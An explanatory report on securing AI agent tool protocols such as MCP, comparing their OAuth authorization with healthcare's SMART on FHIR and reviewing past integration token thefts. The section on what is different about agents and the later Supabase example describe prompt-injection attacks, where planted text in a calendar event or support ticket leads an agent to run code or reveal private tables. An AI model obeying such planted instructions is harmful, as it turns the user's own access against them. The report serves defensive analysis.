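# Security and governance of AI agent tool protocols: lessons from healthcare and identity standards

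## How agents, health apps and logins connect to services

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions by calling software tools. To read a calendar or file a bug report, it has to connect to a service that someone else runs. A tool protocol is a shared set of rules for how agents find and call the tools that other software offers. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024.

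The same underlying problem arose before agents, when hospitals had to let outside apps read patient records and websites had to let people log in with accounts they held elsewhere. Both fields wrote standards that were widely adopted, and discovered their flaws over years of use. MCP draws directly on that work. Its access rules are a selected subset of OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing a password.

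MCP is already large. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement in July 2026 reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the project's four main software libraries, with the TypeScript and Python libraries each past a billion in total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a figure of over 400 million a month, after a fourfold rise that year, and more than 950 servers in the directory for its Claude assistant. Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct count. It probed 28,715 candidate addresses from security search engines and found 7,973 live MCP servers. This method would miss servers inside company networks, so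 the true number is probably much higher.

### Host, client, server and tool call

A person might ask the assistant on their laptop when they are free on Thursday. An online service stores their calendar and runs an MCP server for it. Google, for example, runs one for Google Calendar and separate ones for Gmail, Drive and its other workplace products.

The Model Context Protocol architecture page calls the assistant application the host. The host coordinates the language model, keeps the full conversation and enforces the rules on consent. It creates one client for each server it connects to, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. The server offers the tools and, by design, should receive only the context it needs, which excludes the whole conversation and anything other servers have returned.

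The client first requests a list of tools. Each entry has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema that specifies the tool's arguments. The host passes this list to the model. The model picks the tool that lists events and fills in Thursday's date. The client then sends the server a tool call, a message with the tool's name and those arguments. The server looks up the events and returns them, and the host adds them to the model's input. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without the user naming any. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

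A server can also run on the user's own machine. Under the STDIO transport, defined in the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the server as a program and exchanges messages with it, one per line, over the program's standard input and output. A remote server uses the Streamable HTTP transport instead, and the client sends each message as a web request to a single address (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

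Local and remote servers pose different security problems. A local server takes its credentials from its environment (settings on the machine) and, according to the Model Context Protocol security guidance, runs with the same privileges as the client. The danger depends mostly on which program the user agrees to install. According to the Model Context Protocol, a remote server typically serves many clients, while a local one serves a single client. A remote server therefore needs a way to establish on whose behalf each request is made.

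The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorization optional, and many remote servers don't use it. Of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone who connected, another 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The risk is probably smaller than the share of open servers suggests, because most of those the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. However, one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal sales system, which its operator had mistakenly put online without a login.

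### From refused request to tool call

OAuth has four roles, which Dissanayaka (2026) maps onto MCP in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*. The user is the resource owner, whose data is accessed and whose consent is needed. The MCP client is the OAuth client. The MCP server is the resource server, which holds the data and checks tokens but does not issue them. The authorization server asks the user for consent and issues the tokens. It may belong to the calendar service or to another party, such as the user's employer. Dissanayaka, who works for the identity company WSO2, attributes most confusion about MCP authorization to treating the MCP server and the authorization server as one thing.

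At the start the assistant holds no token for the calendar and may never have contacted its server before. The messages then go in the order that the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays down:

1. The client sends its request without a token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401. The refusal contains the address of a metadata document and, ideally, the scope the client needs. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, in this case permission to read events.
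2. The client fetches the document, which lists the authorization servers whose tokens the calendar server accepts. It selects one and fetches that server's own metadata, which gives the web addresses for consent and for tokens.
3. The client needs an identifier that the authorization server will recognise. Its developer may have arranged one beforehand. Failing that, the client can present the web address of a file that its maker controls, a client ID metadata document (CIMD). It can also register itself on the spot through dynamic client registration (DCR), an older method that MCP is now phasing out.
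4. The client generates a random one-time secret and computes a hash of it. It then opens the user's browser at the authorization server and sends along the hash, the scope, the address of the calendar server and a redirect address, where the answer should go.
5. The user logs in at the authorization server and approves or declines. The password never passes through the client.
6. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with an authorization code attached. If the reply also contains the authorization server's identifier, the client compares it with the one it recorded earlier and stops if they differ.
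7. The client sends the code and the original secret straight to the authorization server, without going through the browser. The authorization server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash it already has. If they match, it returns an access token, the credential that accompanies each later request. It may add a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens.
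8. The client repeats its first request, now with the access token in a header. The calendar server checks that the token is valid, has not expired, names this server as its destination and covers the operation. It then runs the tool and returns Thursday's events.

With Google, a developer does the registration by hand. Under Google's setup instructions, the developer lists the calendar server's scopes in a Google Cloud project and needs a client ID with a setting for AI agents. Some of those scopes allow only reading, and one covers only whether the person is free or busy, which could well be enough for the Thursday question.

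The one-time secret is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It is needed because the browser is the exposed part of the route, where a web address containing a code can end up in a log or with another program on the same device. The browser carries only *c* = SHA-256(*v*), where *v* is the secret. Nobody can feasibly work back from *c* to *v*, so someone who obtains the code cannot exchange it for a token. Desktop agents depend heavily on PKCE because anyone with a copy of the program could extract a permanent password stored in it.

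The authorization server should send a code only to a redirect address that the client has registered. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance requires an exact match, with no wildcards or patterns, for MCP servers that pass users on to another service. Without this check, the code can go to an attacker even if the user approved it on a genuine consent page.

Many OAuth flows add a random "state" value to protect the client. The client ties the value to the user's current browser session and sends it with the consent request, and the authorization server returns it unchanged. The client discards any reply in which the value is missing or different. Without that check, a client might accept a code from somebody else's login, and the agent could write the user's appointments into a stranger's calendar. MCP's core rules leave state optional for ordinary clients.

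### A patient's app follows the same steps

HL7, an organisation founded in 1987, develops the main standards for exchanging health records. In 2014 it published the first trial version of FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a record into resources, such as a patient, a medication order or an observation, that programs can fetch over the web. SMART on FHIR defines how apps use OAuth to get limited access to those records.

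Suppose a patient wants an app on their phone to chart their cholesterol results, which the hospital's system stores as FHIR observations. Under HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the current version of the rules, the app goes through nearly the same exchange as the calendar agent:

| Step | Agent reading a calendar (MCP) | App reading laboratory results (SMART on FHIR) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Before or during the first connection | Once, before the app can run against the record system |
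| Start | The server refuses a request that has no token | The patient opens the app and connects to the hospital |
| Discovery | The refusal contains an address to look up | The app looks at a fixed location under the FHIR server's address |
| Consent | In the browser, at the authorization server | In the browser, if the hospital's policy calls for it |
| Intended destination of the token | `resource` parameter | `aud` parameter |
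| Reply | Code to the redirect address; state optional | Code to the redirect address; state mandatory |
| PKCE | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Use | Tool call with the access token | FHIR request with the access token |

The app would ask for a scope such as `patient/Observation.rs`, which allows it to read and search one patient's observations. HL7 is stricter than MCP on some details. It requires state values to have at least 122 bits of randomness, which makes them impractical to guess. It also recommends that access tokens last no longer than an hour, and notes that authorization codes usually expire within about a minute. HL7's `aud` parameter does the same job as MCP's `resource` parameter. HL7 introduced `aud` before the general OAuth standard for this existed, and has kept the name to avoid breaking working apps.

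The order differs in that the hospital's authorization server already has the app's redirect addresses on file when the patient first opens the app, and the process does not start with a refused request.

These flows are not logins in the strict sense, because an OAuth access token lets a program into an account without necessarily providing a reliable statement of who the user is. Two other standards provide that statement. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), whose current version dates from 2005, is common in workplaces. The employer's login system sends a signed XML statement of the user's identity through the browser to the service. OpenID Connect, from 2014, adds a signed identity token to the OAuth flow. A SMART app that needs the user's identity requests OpenID Connect scopes and receives the identity token with the access token. MCP also draws on OpenID Connect, whose discovery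 format is one of two that an authorization server may use to publish its metadata.

### What is different about agents

The patient's app runs code that its developer wrote, and the same button produces the same request every time. An agent's next call depends on how a model interprets everything in its context, including text by people the user has never met. Anyone who can send a calendar invitation, for example, can write the event description that the model reads. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations, models follow instructions in the content they read and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in an email, a web page or a calendar event.

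The post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious event description, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Every OAuth check can succeed in such a case, because the user consented, the token is valid and reading the event is within its scope. There was no control between reading untrusted text and using the more dangerous tool. Because people routinely combine tools from several servers, the post treats risk as a property of the whole session, which no single server can assess.

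OAuth records consent once, when the user clicks "approve", but an agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards, so one approval now covers more than it used to. Dissanayaka argues that the agent's own software must check whether a later action is still what the user wanted, since a valid token cannot establish that. That seems right, though it leaves the hardest part of the problem to the least standardised component.

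Agents also connect to servers without prior arrangement. When a user pastes in the address of a calendar server, the client may have to deal with an authorization server whose operator has never heard of that client. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues found, 1,118 advertised automatic registration. Healthcare differs only in degree, since Google's calendar server requires a client that a developer has set up beforehand, and HL7 encourages record systems to consider automatic registration.

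Google owns both the calendar and the MCP server in front of it. If the MCP server came from another company, it would have to act as an OAuth client of the calendar service, with a second consent and a second token. The user's question about Thursday would then depend on two grants of access, one for the agent to use the server and one for the server to use the calendar. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they could test from end to end. That share, 68%, may not hold for remote servers in general, because all 119 supported automatic registration and the study had to leave out servers behind strict company controls. Integration vendors, which connect many customers' accounts and hold credentials for them, worked this way well before MCP.

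Healthcare and agent protocols are already used together in some places. The US government's guide *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* describes MCP as a layer on top of FHIR that turns an agent's tool call into a FHIR request. In the guide's example, an agent proposes an order, which a human still has to sign. There is little experience of this so far. *Emerging Agent Communication Protocols for Healthcare AI Systems* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed thirteen healthcare studies of MCP or a related protocol for communication between agents, and none of them reported a prospective trial with real patients.

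A lesson from an earlier failure therefore applies to agents only when the component that failed is also present in the agent system. An authorization server that sends codes to unregistered addresses endangers both the calendar agent and the cholesterol app, since both rely on the redirect. A mistake in verifying the signature on a SAML statement matters to MCP only if the authorization server relies on a SAML login. Even a good security record for health apps would not show that agents are safe from planted instructions, because a conventional health app has no model that could follow them.

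## What past integration breaches show

Some attackers reach a service's data through another program that users have already connected to it. Because that program already has access, the attackers don't need a password for the service or a flaw in it. Six cases between 2017 and 2026 have detailed public accounts. Most of these accounts come from the companies involved, which know the most about what happened but also have reasons to play down their losses. One of the six cases, at Facebook, fits this pattern only loosely, but the fault behind it could occur in any system that issues tokens.

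### A false app on a genuine consent page

In May 2017 many Gmail users received what looked like an invitation to a Google Doc from someone they knew. The link led to an attacker's application, which asked for access to the user's account. According to Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017), if the user approved, the application sent the same invitation to the user's contacts. Google ended the campaign within an hour. Google said it affected fewer than 0.1% of its users, and SecurityWeek put the number at more than a million.

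Bojan, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, showed that the application asked for full access to mail as well as contacts. Google said, in a statement reproduced by Fordham University (2017), that the campaign used contact information and exposed nothing else. So the loss was small partly because Google acted quickly and partly because the attacker used so little of the access.

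PKCE, the state value and strict matching of redirect addresses would not have helped, because the attacker's application was a properly registered client whose name had not been checked. André DeMarre had warned the OAuth working group about this attack in October 2011, and he recirculated his message in *Phishing with Client Application Name Spoofing* (DeMarre, 2012). He explained that a developer could register an app under a trusted company's name, and the authorization server would then show users that name as if it had been verified. He also foresaw that such an app might use its victims' accounts to send out more links, "becoming a sort of worm".

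DeMarre thought that policing names would be very expensive, so he suggested more careful wording instead. The consent page could say "An application calling itself Google, Inc." and show the web address where the app operates. Members of the group agreed that the warning belonged in OAuth's security guidance. The attack still worked on Google users more than five years later, which suggests that written guidance does little unless someone is required to follow it.

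Google then announced stricter checks on app names and a risk assessment for new web apps that request user data, in *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users* (Agarwal, 2017). Some apps would need a manual review of three to seven business days, and users could not approve them until it was finished. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at the security company Proofpoint could still submit apps under deceptive names. Google's remedy also depends on developers registering in advance, but many MCP clients now register themselves automatically.

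### A token for the wrong person

Facebook's "View As" feature let people see how their own profile looked to another user. In July 2017, Facebook introduced a video upload tool that sometimes appeared inside this view. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) found that when this happened, the tool generated a token for the other user, with full permissions. Facebook's software should have issued a token only for the logged-in user, and only with the permissions needed to upload a video.

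Three bugs combined to create the Facebook vulnerability, which lasted 14 months. *An Update on the Security Issue* (Rosen, 2018) describes how the attackers started from accounts they controlled and moved through lists of friends, first to about 400,000 people and then to about 30 million. For 14 million of them, the attackers obtained details such as religion, recent searches and the last ten places they had checked in. Rosen, then a Facebook vice president, dates the first unusual activity to 14 September 2018. Facebook recognised it as an attack on 25 September and closed the vulnerability within two days. The Irish regulator later fined the company €251 million, €240 million of it for failures in design and default settings.

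Millions of people also use Facebook to log in to other companies' apps, so the stolen tokens might have given attackers access to those apps. *Facebook Login update* (Rosen, 2018) reported no evidence that this had happened. Facebook reset the tokens of 90 million accounts, which protected every app that regularly checked that its users' tokens were still valid. Some developers might not have been checking, so Facebook had to build a separate tool to help them find affected users and log them out. An agent system that checks a token only at login would likewise leave an attacker logged in after the token was reset.

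### Tokens in the vendors' databases

The hosting service Heroku and Travis CI, which runs automated tests on code, both held OAuth tokens for their customers' accounts at GitHub, where the code was stored. According to Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review*, an intruder entered a Heroku database on 7 April 2022 and downloaded the tokens. The intruder got in with a software account's token, taken from an archived private repository of Heroku's source code. Heroku believes the intruder reached that repository through another company's integration, but never established which.

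For most of the accounts, the intruder only listed the organisations the user belonged to. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) describes the rest of the attack as highly targeted. The intruder chose organisations from those lists, looked through their private repositories and copied some of them. Dozens of organisations had code stolen this way.

One victim was npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages, whose private code contained keys to its cloud storage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). GitHub noticed the campaign on 12 April because somebody was using one of those keys. At first it believed the intruder had not reached any user account data. Six weeks later, GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) disclosed that the intruder had taken an old backup containing about 100,000 users' names, email addresses and password hashes, along with metadata for all private packages as of April 2021. GitHub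 found no sign that the intruder had altered any package. Altered packages could have done much more harm, because other developers' software installs packages automatically.

GitHub could rule out its own systems as the source of the stolen tokens because it does not store them in a usable form. An issuer can do this because it only needs to recognise a token when somebody presents it. Heroku had to present the tokens itself, so it needed them in full. Encrypting the database helps, but the vendor's software must still be able to decrypt a token whenever it makes a call, so safer storage seems unlikely to be a perfect fix.

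In *Plans to Re-enable the GitHub Integration* (2022), Heroku also acknowledged that the only suitable GitHub scope for its tokens gave it "greater access than we need". Narrower permissions required changes by both companies, and customers were waiting, so Heroku restored the connection on 25 May with the same broad scope.

Travis CI disputes part of this history. It says that the intruder took a key linking Heroku and Travis CI, that the key gave no access to customers' repositories, and that no customer data was exposed. GitHub had "high confidence" that the intruder used tokens from both companies' apps to download private code. GitHub's version deserves more weight because the requests arrived at its own servers. On 18 April, GitHub told Consensys (2022), a blockchain software company, that the breach had affected it, and Consensys switched off its Travis CI connection less than two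 hours later.

Three years later the same kind of theft hit Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many organisations using Drift had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thief used Drift's tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of those records, then searched them for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

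Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. By 28 August, Google's investigators had found that the attacker also held tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. According to Salesloft's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker had been in its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens there.

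In November 2025 Salesforce noticed requests that used tokens belonging to Gainsight, a vendor whose software connects to Salesforce, but came from IP addresses Gainsight did not use. Someone then emailed investigators a file of 285 such tokens. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, writes that customers had issued the oldest in October 2017 and the newest in August 2023. The thief tested about 250 of them on 22 October 2025 and used the ones that worked from 16 to 19 November, when Salesforce revoked them all.

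Nobody has found out where the stolen tokens came from. Gainsight keeps its logs for a year, and the theft probably happened at least two years earlier. Parameswaran blames tokens that could stay valid indefinitely, which were common in the industry. If tokens stay valid for longer than a vendor keeps its logs, the vendor may never be able to find out how they were stolen.

The number of victims is uncertain too. The group ShinyHunters claimed to have accessed data from hundreds of organisations, according to FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. Gainsight's *Supporting our customers and community* mentions only "a handful of customers" with affected data. Thieves tend to exaggerate the number of victims, and vendors tend to minimise it. If the file was complete and each customer had one token, there were at most 285 victims.

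Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) treats the Drift and Gainsight thefts as one pattern, in which attackers target vendors whose products many Salesforce customers have already approved.

### The same theft at an AI company

Context.ai offered an "AI Office Suite" that individuals could connect to their Google accounts. Trend Micro traces the breach to malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In March the company discovered an intruder in its AWS environment, hired investigators, warned one customer and shut the environment down. It did not yet know about any token theft. In April, after hearing from the hosting company Vercel, it concluded in its *Security Update* that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens.

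The breach at Context.ai reached Vercel, which was not a customer, because at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account. Vercel (2026) explains that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables. These variables are stored settings that can include credentials for other services. The attacker decrypted the ones Vercel had classed as non-sensitive. Vercel warned that the Context.ai breach might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

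No model misbehaved in this case, and no tool protocol failed. Context.ai was in the same position as Heroku four years earlier. The difference that matters for agents is that a single employee can connect an AI assistant in a minute, whereas connecting a vendor such as Drift is usually a company decision.

### The six cases compared

The final column in the table is a judgement about which control would have reduced the loss most.

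| Case | Entry point | Credential taken | Reach | Time to detection | Number affected | Limiting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Docs worm, 2017 | Consent to a falsely named app | Tokens that users approved | Mail and contacts | Google ended it within an hour | Under 0.1% of Google's users | Review of an app before users can approve it |
| Facebook, 2018 | Fault in issuing tokens | Access tokens for other users | Whole accounts | 11 days from the first unusual activity | About 30 million people | Tokens only for the logged-in user and the task at hand |
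| Heroku and Travis CI, 2022 | Machine account's token in source code | Stored GitHub tokens | Private code and the keys in it | 5 days | Dozens of organisations | Narrower scopes |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Vendor's GitHub account | Stored tokens for several services | Salesforce records, some email | 12 days from first known use to revocation | Over 700 organisations, potentially | Narrower scopes, and limits on where tokens work |
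| Gainsight, 2025 | Unknown | 285 old Salesforce tokens | Salesforce records | 28 days from the first test | From a handful to hundreds of organisations | Expiry |
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Malware at the vendor | Stored Google tokens | A work account, then Vercel's systems | About two months | Hundreds of users, potentially | Employer's approval before staff connect work accounts |

In three of the four vendor thefts, the vendor learned of the problem from another company. GitHub alerted Heroku, Salesforce alerted Gainsight and Vercel alerted Context.ai. A thief with a stolen token sends requests directly to the service that holds the data and doesn't need to touch the vendor's systems again. With agents, the operator of the calendar or database will therefore probably notice anything odd first, and it can react faster if it can tell which vendor's token is behind each request.

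Restricting the IP addresses from which a token can be used would have stopped the Gainsight thief, whose requests came from outside addresses. It would have been less certain to stop the Drift thief, who had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have sent requests from there, although most of the addresses that Larsen and colleagues published belong to the anonymity network Tor.

The six disclosed breaches do not give a breach rate, because nobody publishes how many vendors held tokens safely over the same years, and a small vendor may never notice a theft. They therefore do not show whether connecting through OAuth is riskier than the older practice of handing over passwords, though the older practice was probably worse. The six cases also exclude weaknesses found without a known theft, such as those in Alissa Knight's tests of health interfaces or in the dispute over MCP's STDIO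 transport. False claims of treatment purpose in US record exchange are a separate problem.

Healthcare's best-known recent breach, at Change Healthcare, does not belong in the table because no interoperability standard failed. Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processes medical claims and payments for much of the United States. In February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to enter its network through a remote-access portal that did not require a second login factor, as UnitedHealth's chief executive Andrew Witty told Congress that May. Better FHIR or OAuth rules would not have kept them out. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not process claims because so many of them depended on one company. An integration vendor or agent gateway with thousands of customers creates the same kind of dependence, however well it follows the protocol.

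### What narrowing and expiry would save

A rough calculation shows how much each control can achieve. Let *N* be the number of customers connected to a vendor, *r* the number of records that each customer's token reaches, and *v* the share of stolen tokens that still work when the thief tries them. Then

exposure = *N* × *r* × *v*

Gainsight's file gives *N* = 285, counting one token per customer. If each token can reach *r* = 100,000 records (an invented figure) and every token works, the exposure is 285 × 100,000 × 1 = 28.5 million records. Limiting each token to a tenth of those records cuts the exposure to 2.85 million.

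The effect of expiry depends on how long the thief waits. Suppose that each token stops working after a year unless the customer reconnects:

| Controls | Thief uses the tokens at once | Thief waits two years |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access, no expiry | 28.5 million | 28.5 million |
| A tenth of the records, no expiry | 2.85 million | 2.85 million |
| Broad access, one-year expiry | 28.5 million | 0 |
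| A tenth of the records, one-year expiry | 2.85 million | 0 |

The right-hand column resembles the Gainsight case. The newest token in that case was already more than two years old, so a one-year limit would have left the thief with no working tokens. Even without a limit, some tokens had probably stopped working. Parameswaran reports that only about 23% of the tokens still existed in Gainsight's systems by late November 2025, because customers had changed their credentials over the years. If each change also cancelled the old token, *v* was about 0.23 and the broad exposure was about 6.6 million records.

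The Drift breach belongs in the left-hand column. The attacker used the stolen tokens within months, and a vendor in normal operation always holds a valid token for each customer, whatever the expiry period. Only narrower access or a quicker response would have reduced the loss.

Very short token lifetimes help against a fast thief only if they also apply to refresh tokens, because vendors typically store both access and refresh tokens. Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours and lets each refresh token work only once, so a copied token soon becomes useless. It also added PKCE, which is worth having but would not have stopped this theft, because the thief had tokens that were already issued.

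The formula leaves out the credentials that thieves find inside the records. If one record in 100,000 contains a working password or cloud key, 28.5 million records would contain 285, and each may open another system. With 2.85 million records, there would be about 28. The actual reduction could be larger or smaller because credentials are not spread evenly. Customers sometimes paste passwords into support tickets, for example, so an integration that doesn't need the tickets should not be able to read them.

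### How well the old pattern fits agents

If agents have inherited these weaknesses, we would expect thieves to target companies that store tokens for many agent users, people to approve or install impostors, and servers shared by many customers to sometimes give one customer's data to another. The evidence for the last prediction is thinner because it rests mainly on the Facebook case. None of the three is a true forecast, because two of the incidents that fit them had already happened by the end of 2025.

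Context.ai closely fits the first expectation. More such thefts seem likely, because many MCP servers are themselves OAuth clients of another service and have to protect tokens, as Heroku had to. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) recommends choosing a server run by the service itself, such as GitHub's own server for GitHub. One fewer company then holds the user's tokens.

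The second expectation holds only in part. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package that posed as an MCP server from the email service Postmark. After several harmless versions, an update began sending a copy of each outgoing email to an address the package's author controlled. As in the 2017 Google Docs attack, users had trusted a familiar name. But they had installed a false server rather than approved a false client, and no consent page was involved. A review before listing would have found nothing wrong with the early versions, so someone would have had to check the updates too.

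Asana's MCP server matches the third. A flaw in how the project management company separated its customers, which the Coalition for Secure AI dates to May 2025, let data cross from one organisation to another and affected up to 1,000 enterprises. The server did not check that the data in each response belonged to the organisation that had asked for it. A valid token is not enough to establish this unless the server compares the token's owner with the owner of every record it returns.

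The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, sorts 34 numbered threats into three tiers. Seven are specific to MCP, eight are known threats that take a new form or grow worse there, and 19 are conventional. The three expectations are spread across all of the tiers:

| Expectation from past breaches | Agent incident | Closest entries in the Coalition's list |
|---|---|---|
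| Theft of stored tokens | Context.ai, 2026 | Token theft (16, conventional) |
| Trust in an impostor | postmark-mcp, 2025 | Confusingly similar names (5, MCP-specific); supply chain compromise (25) and malicious updates (32), both conventional |
| One customer sees another's data | Asana, 2025 | Improper separation of tenants (10, new form in MCP) |

The numbers are labels and do not rank the threats by likelihood or harm. An operator who started with the MCP-specific tier because it looks new would reach token theft late, even though token theft accounts for four of the six breaches above. The list has no exact entry for a fake client on a genuine consent page. Identity spoofing (1) and user fatigue from approval requests (13) each cover part of it.

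Several of the remaining entries, such as poisoned tool descriptions and prompt injection, have no counterpart in the older breaches. No AI model sat between the token and the data at Heroku or Gainsight. Drift included an AI agent, but the attacker used the stolen tokens directly. The older cases therefore cannot show how often hidden instructions will succeed.

Past integration breaches help show how to limit the damage from an attack. The Coalition cites a demonstration with the database company Supabase, in which text in a support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to reveal private tables through a connected MCP server. The attack required both a model that followed the planted text and a server with direct access to the whole database. Heroku's integration also had overly broad access in 2022, and narrower permissions would have reduced the loss in both cases.

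## Deciding which clients and servers may connect

An operator who puts an MCP server online first has to decide whether callers need to identify themselves. Some servers don't need to require this. For example, a server that searches public documentation gives callers only what a public website would, and a login would mostly keep people away. The operator may still want rate limits, because traffic costs money.

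Leaving a server open is hard to justify once its tools can reach private data, change anything or spend money. Operators also do this by accident, as with the internal sales system and its 5,000 customer records. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers often treat authentication as an add-on. MCP makes authorization optional, so an operator can leave out a login without noticing and still comply with the protocol. Server software could prevent many of these accidents by refusing remote calls until the operator sets up a login or explicitly chooses to do without one.

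A fixed token or API key is the simplest kind of login. It suits one person or a small team, but the operator has to hand out and replace every key, and a key reveals little about which program is using it. OAuth works better when there are many users, and it also requires the authorization server to identify the program requesting access.

### What a client has to establish

According to a Model Context Protocol post from August 2025, the authorization server needs a client's redirect address and name, and it shows the name on the consent page. If either is false, a user who means to approve one program can give access to another.

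Clients and servers often have no prior arrangement, so under the Model Context Protocol registration rules, a client should use an existing registration if it has one, then a Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD), then Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). If none of these works, the client should ask the user to type in the details. Healthcare and identity standards also use signed statements from a trusted third party.

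| Method | What the authorization server checks | Who does the work | What speaks for it | How an impostor could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | The client ID and redirect address match an existing record | The developer or user, and sometimes a reviewer | A person can vet the developer beforehand | A reviewer misses a false name, or a fake program reuses a desktop client's ID |
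| DCR | The request is well formed, and often nothing more | Software on both sides | Strangers can connect at once | The server accepts a false name without checking it |
| CIMD | The file at the client's web address names that same address and lists the redirect address | The client's maker hosts a file, and the authorization server fetches it | One stable identity, tied to a domain | The user overlooks an unfamiliar domain, or a fake program on the user's machine claims a genuine client's address |
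| Signed statement | A party the server trusts has vouched for the client | The third party vets the client's maker, which has to protect a signing key | An outsider has checked the client's maker | The third party makes a mistake, or the client's maker loses its key |

### Registering in advance

Health apps mostly rely on pre-registration. For an app to read records from hospitals that use Epic, one of the largest US record vendors, its developer registers it with Epic, declares its redirect addresses and the data it needs, and receives a client ID. Hospitals then enable that ID, although Epic distributes it automatically for some patient-facing apps. One registration can serve many hospitals because a few vendors supply most of them.

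Agents have no such hub. If 50 clients each registered with 2,000 authorization servers (both figures are invented), their makers would need 100,000 registrations. A server may also not exist yet when a client ships, as Carleton and Parecki (2025) note in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, the proposal that brought CIMD into MCP. Users could register the client themselves, but few would want to copy identifiers from one settings page to another.

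Carleton and Parecki still think pre-registration is best when the two sides already know each other, as a bank and its software supplier do. Its effectiveness depends on how well apps are reviewed. The fake Google Docs app of 2017, for example, had a valid registration under a false name. Pre-registration also does little for desktop programs, because every copy contains the client ID, which another program can present as its own. A vendor that reviews apps could also delay those that compete with its own products, so it should publish its criteria.

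### Why MCP adopted automatic registration and then moved away from it

MCP's first version, in November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 revision added OAuth and, as Zhou and colleagues recount, recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). With DCR, a client sends its name and redirect addresses to a registration address at the authorization server, which stores them and returns a new client ID without anyone having to approve the request.

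The engineer Kenton Varda, quoted by Willison (2025), says agents needed dynamic client registration (DCR) because OAuth had always assumed that a client's developer knew which service the client would talk to, and agents don't know that in advance. He adds that "practically nobody" had implemented DCR before MCP. AuthZed, a company that sells authorization software, cites a test by Obsidian Security in which only 4% of 660 ordinary authorization endpoints supported it. Of the MCP servers with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues found, 46% advertised it. The samples differ, but MCP seems to have made a little-used standard common.

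Once DCR was widely used, it proved awkward to run. According to the August 2025 Model Context Protocol post, each installation of a client usually gets its own ID. If 1,000 employees each use the same assistant on two computers, one authorization server may hold 2,000 records for one application, and an administrator who wants to block it has to find every record. Anyone can add records, so the operator also has to prevent them from flooding the database.

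When a server deletes an old client record, it also loses the redirect address it trusted for that client. If the client returns with the deleted ID, the server can't safely send the browser back with an error message, so the client may never receive notice that its ID has stopped working.

In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol rules recommended CIMD instead of DCR, and Carleton and Parecki's proposal reduced DCR to an option. The July 2026 revision formally deprecated DCR. According to the protocol's release post, DCR still works, but a later version will remove it after at least twelve months' notice.

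These were mostly complaints about administration. The August 2025 post describes impersonation as a separate problem that exists regardless of how clients register. The 2026 measurement by Zhou and colleagues later provided evidence of how badly DCR performed as a security control.

### What the 2026 measurement found

Zhou and colleagues identified live servers by sending each candidate address an MCP opening message. Two researchers checked a random 100 of those that answered and found a single false match. The 40.55% that had no login were of no use for studying OAuth, which required servers that the researchers could test from end to end. Very few qualified:

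| Stage | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Candidate addresses | 28,715 |
| Live remote MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Servers that use OAuth | 2,428 |
| Servers that advertise DCR | 1,118 |
| After removal of 387 duplicates | 731 |
| Testable from end to end | 119 |

The researchers used only dynamic client registration (DCR) because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. Of the 612 servers dropped at the last stage, 316 had strict enterprise access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, 50 advertised DCR without offering it, 32 needed no login, and 7 returned an answer before any user had done anything.

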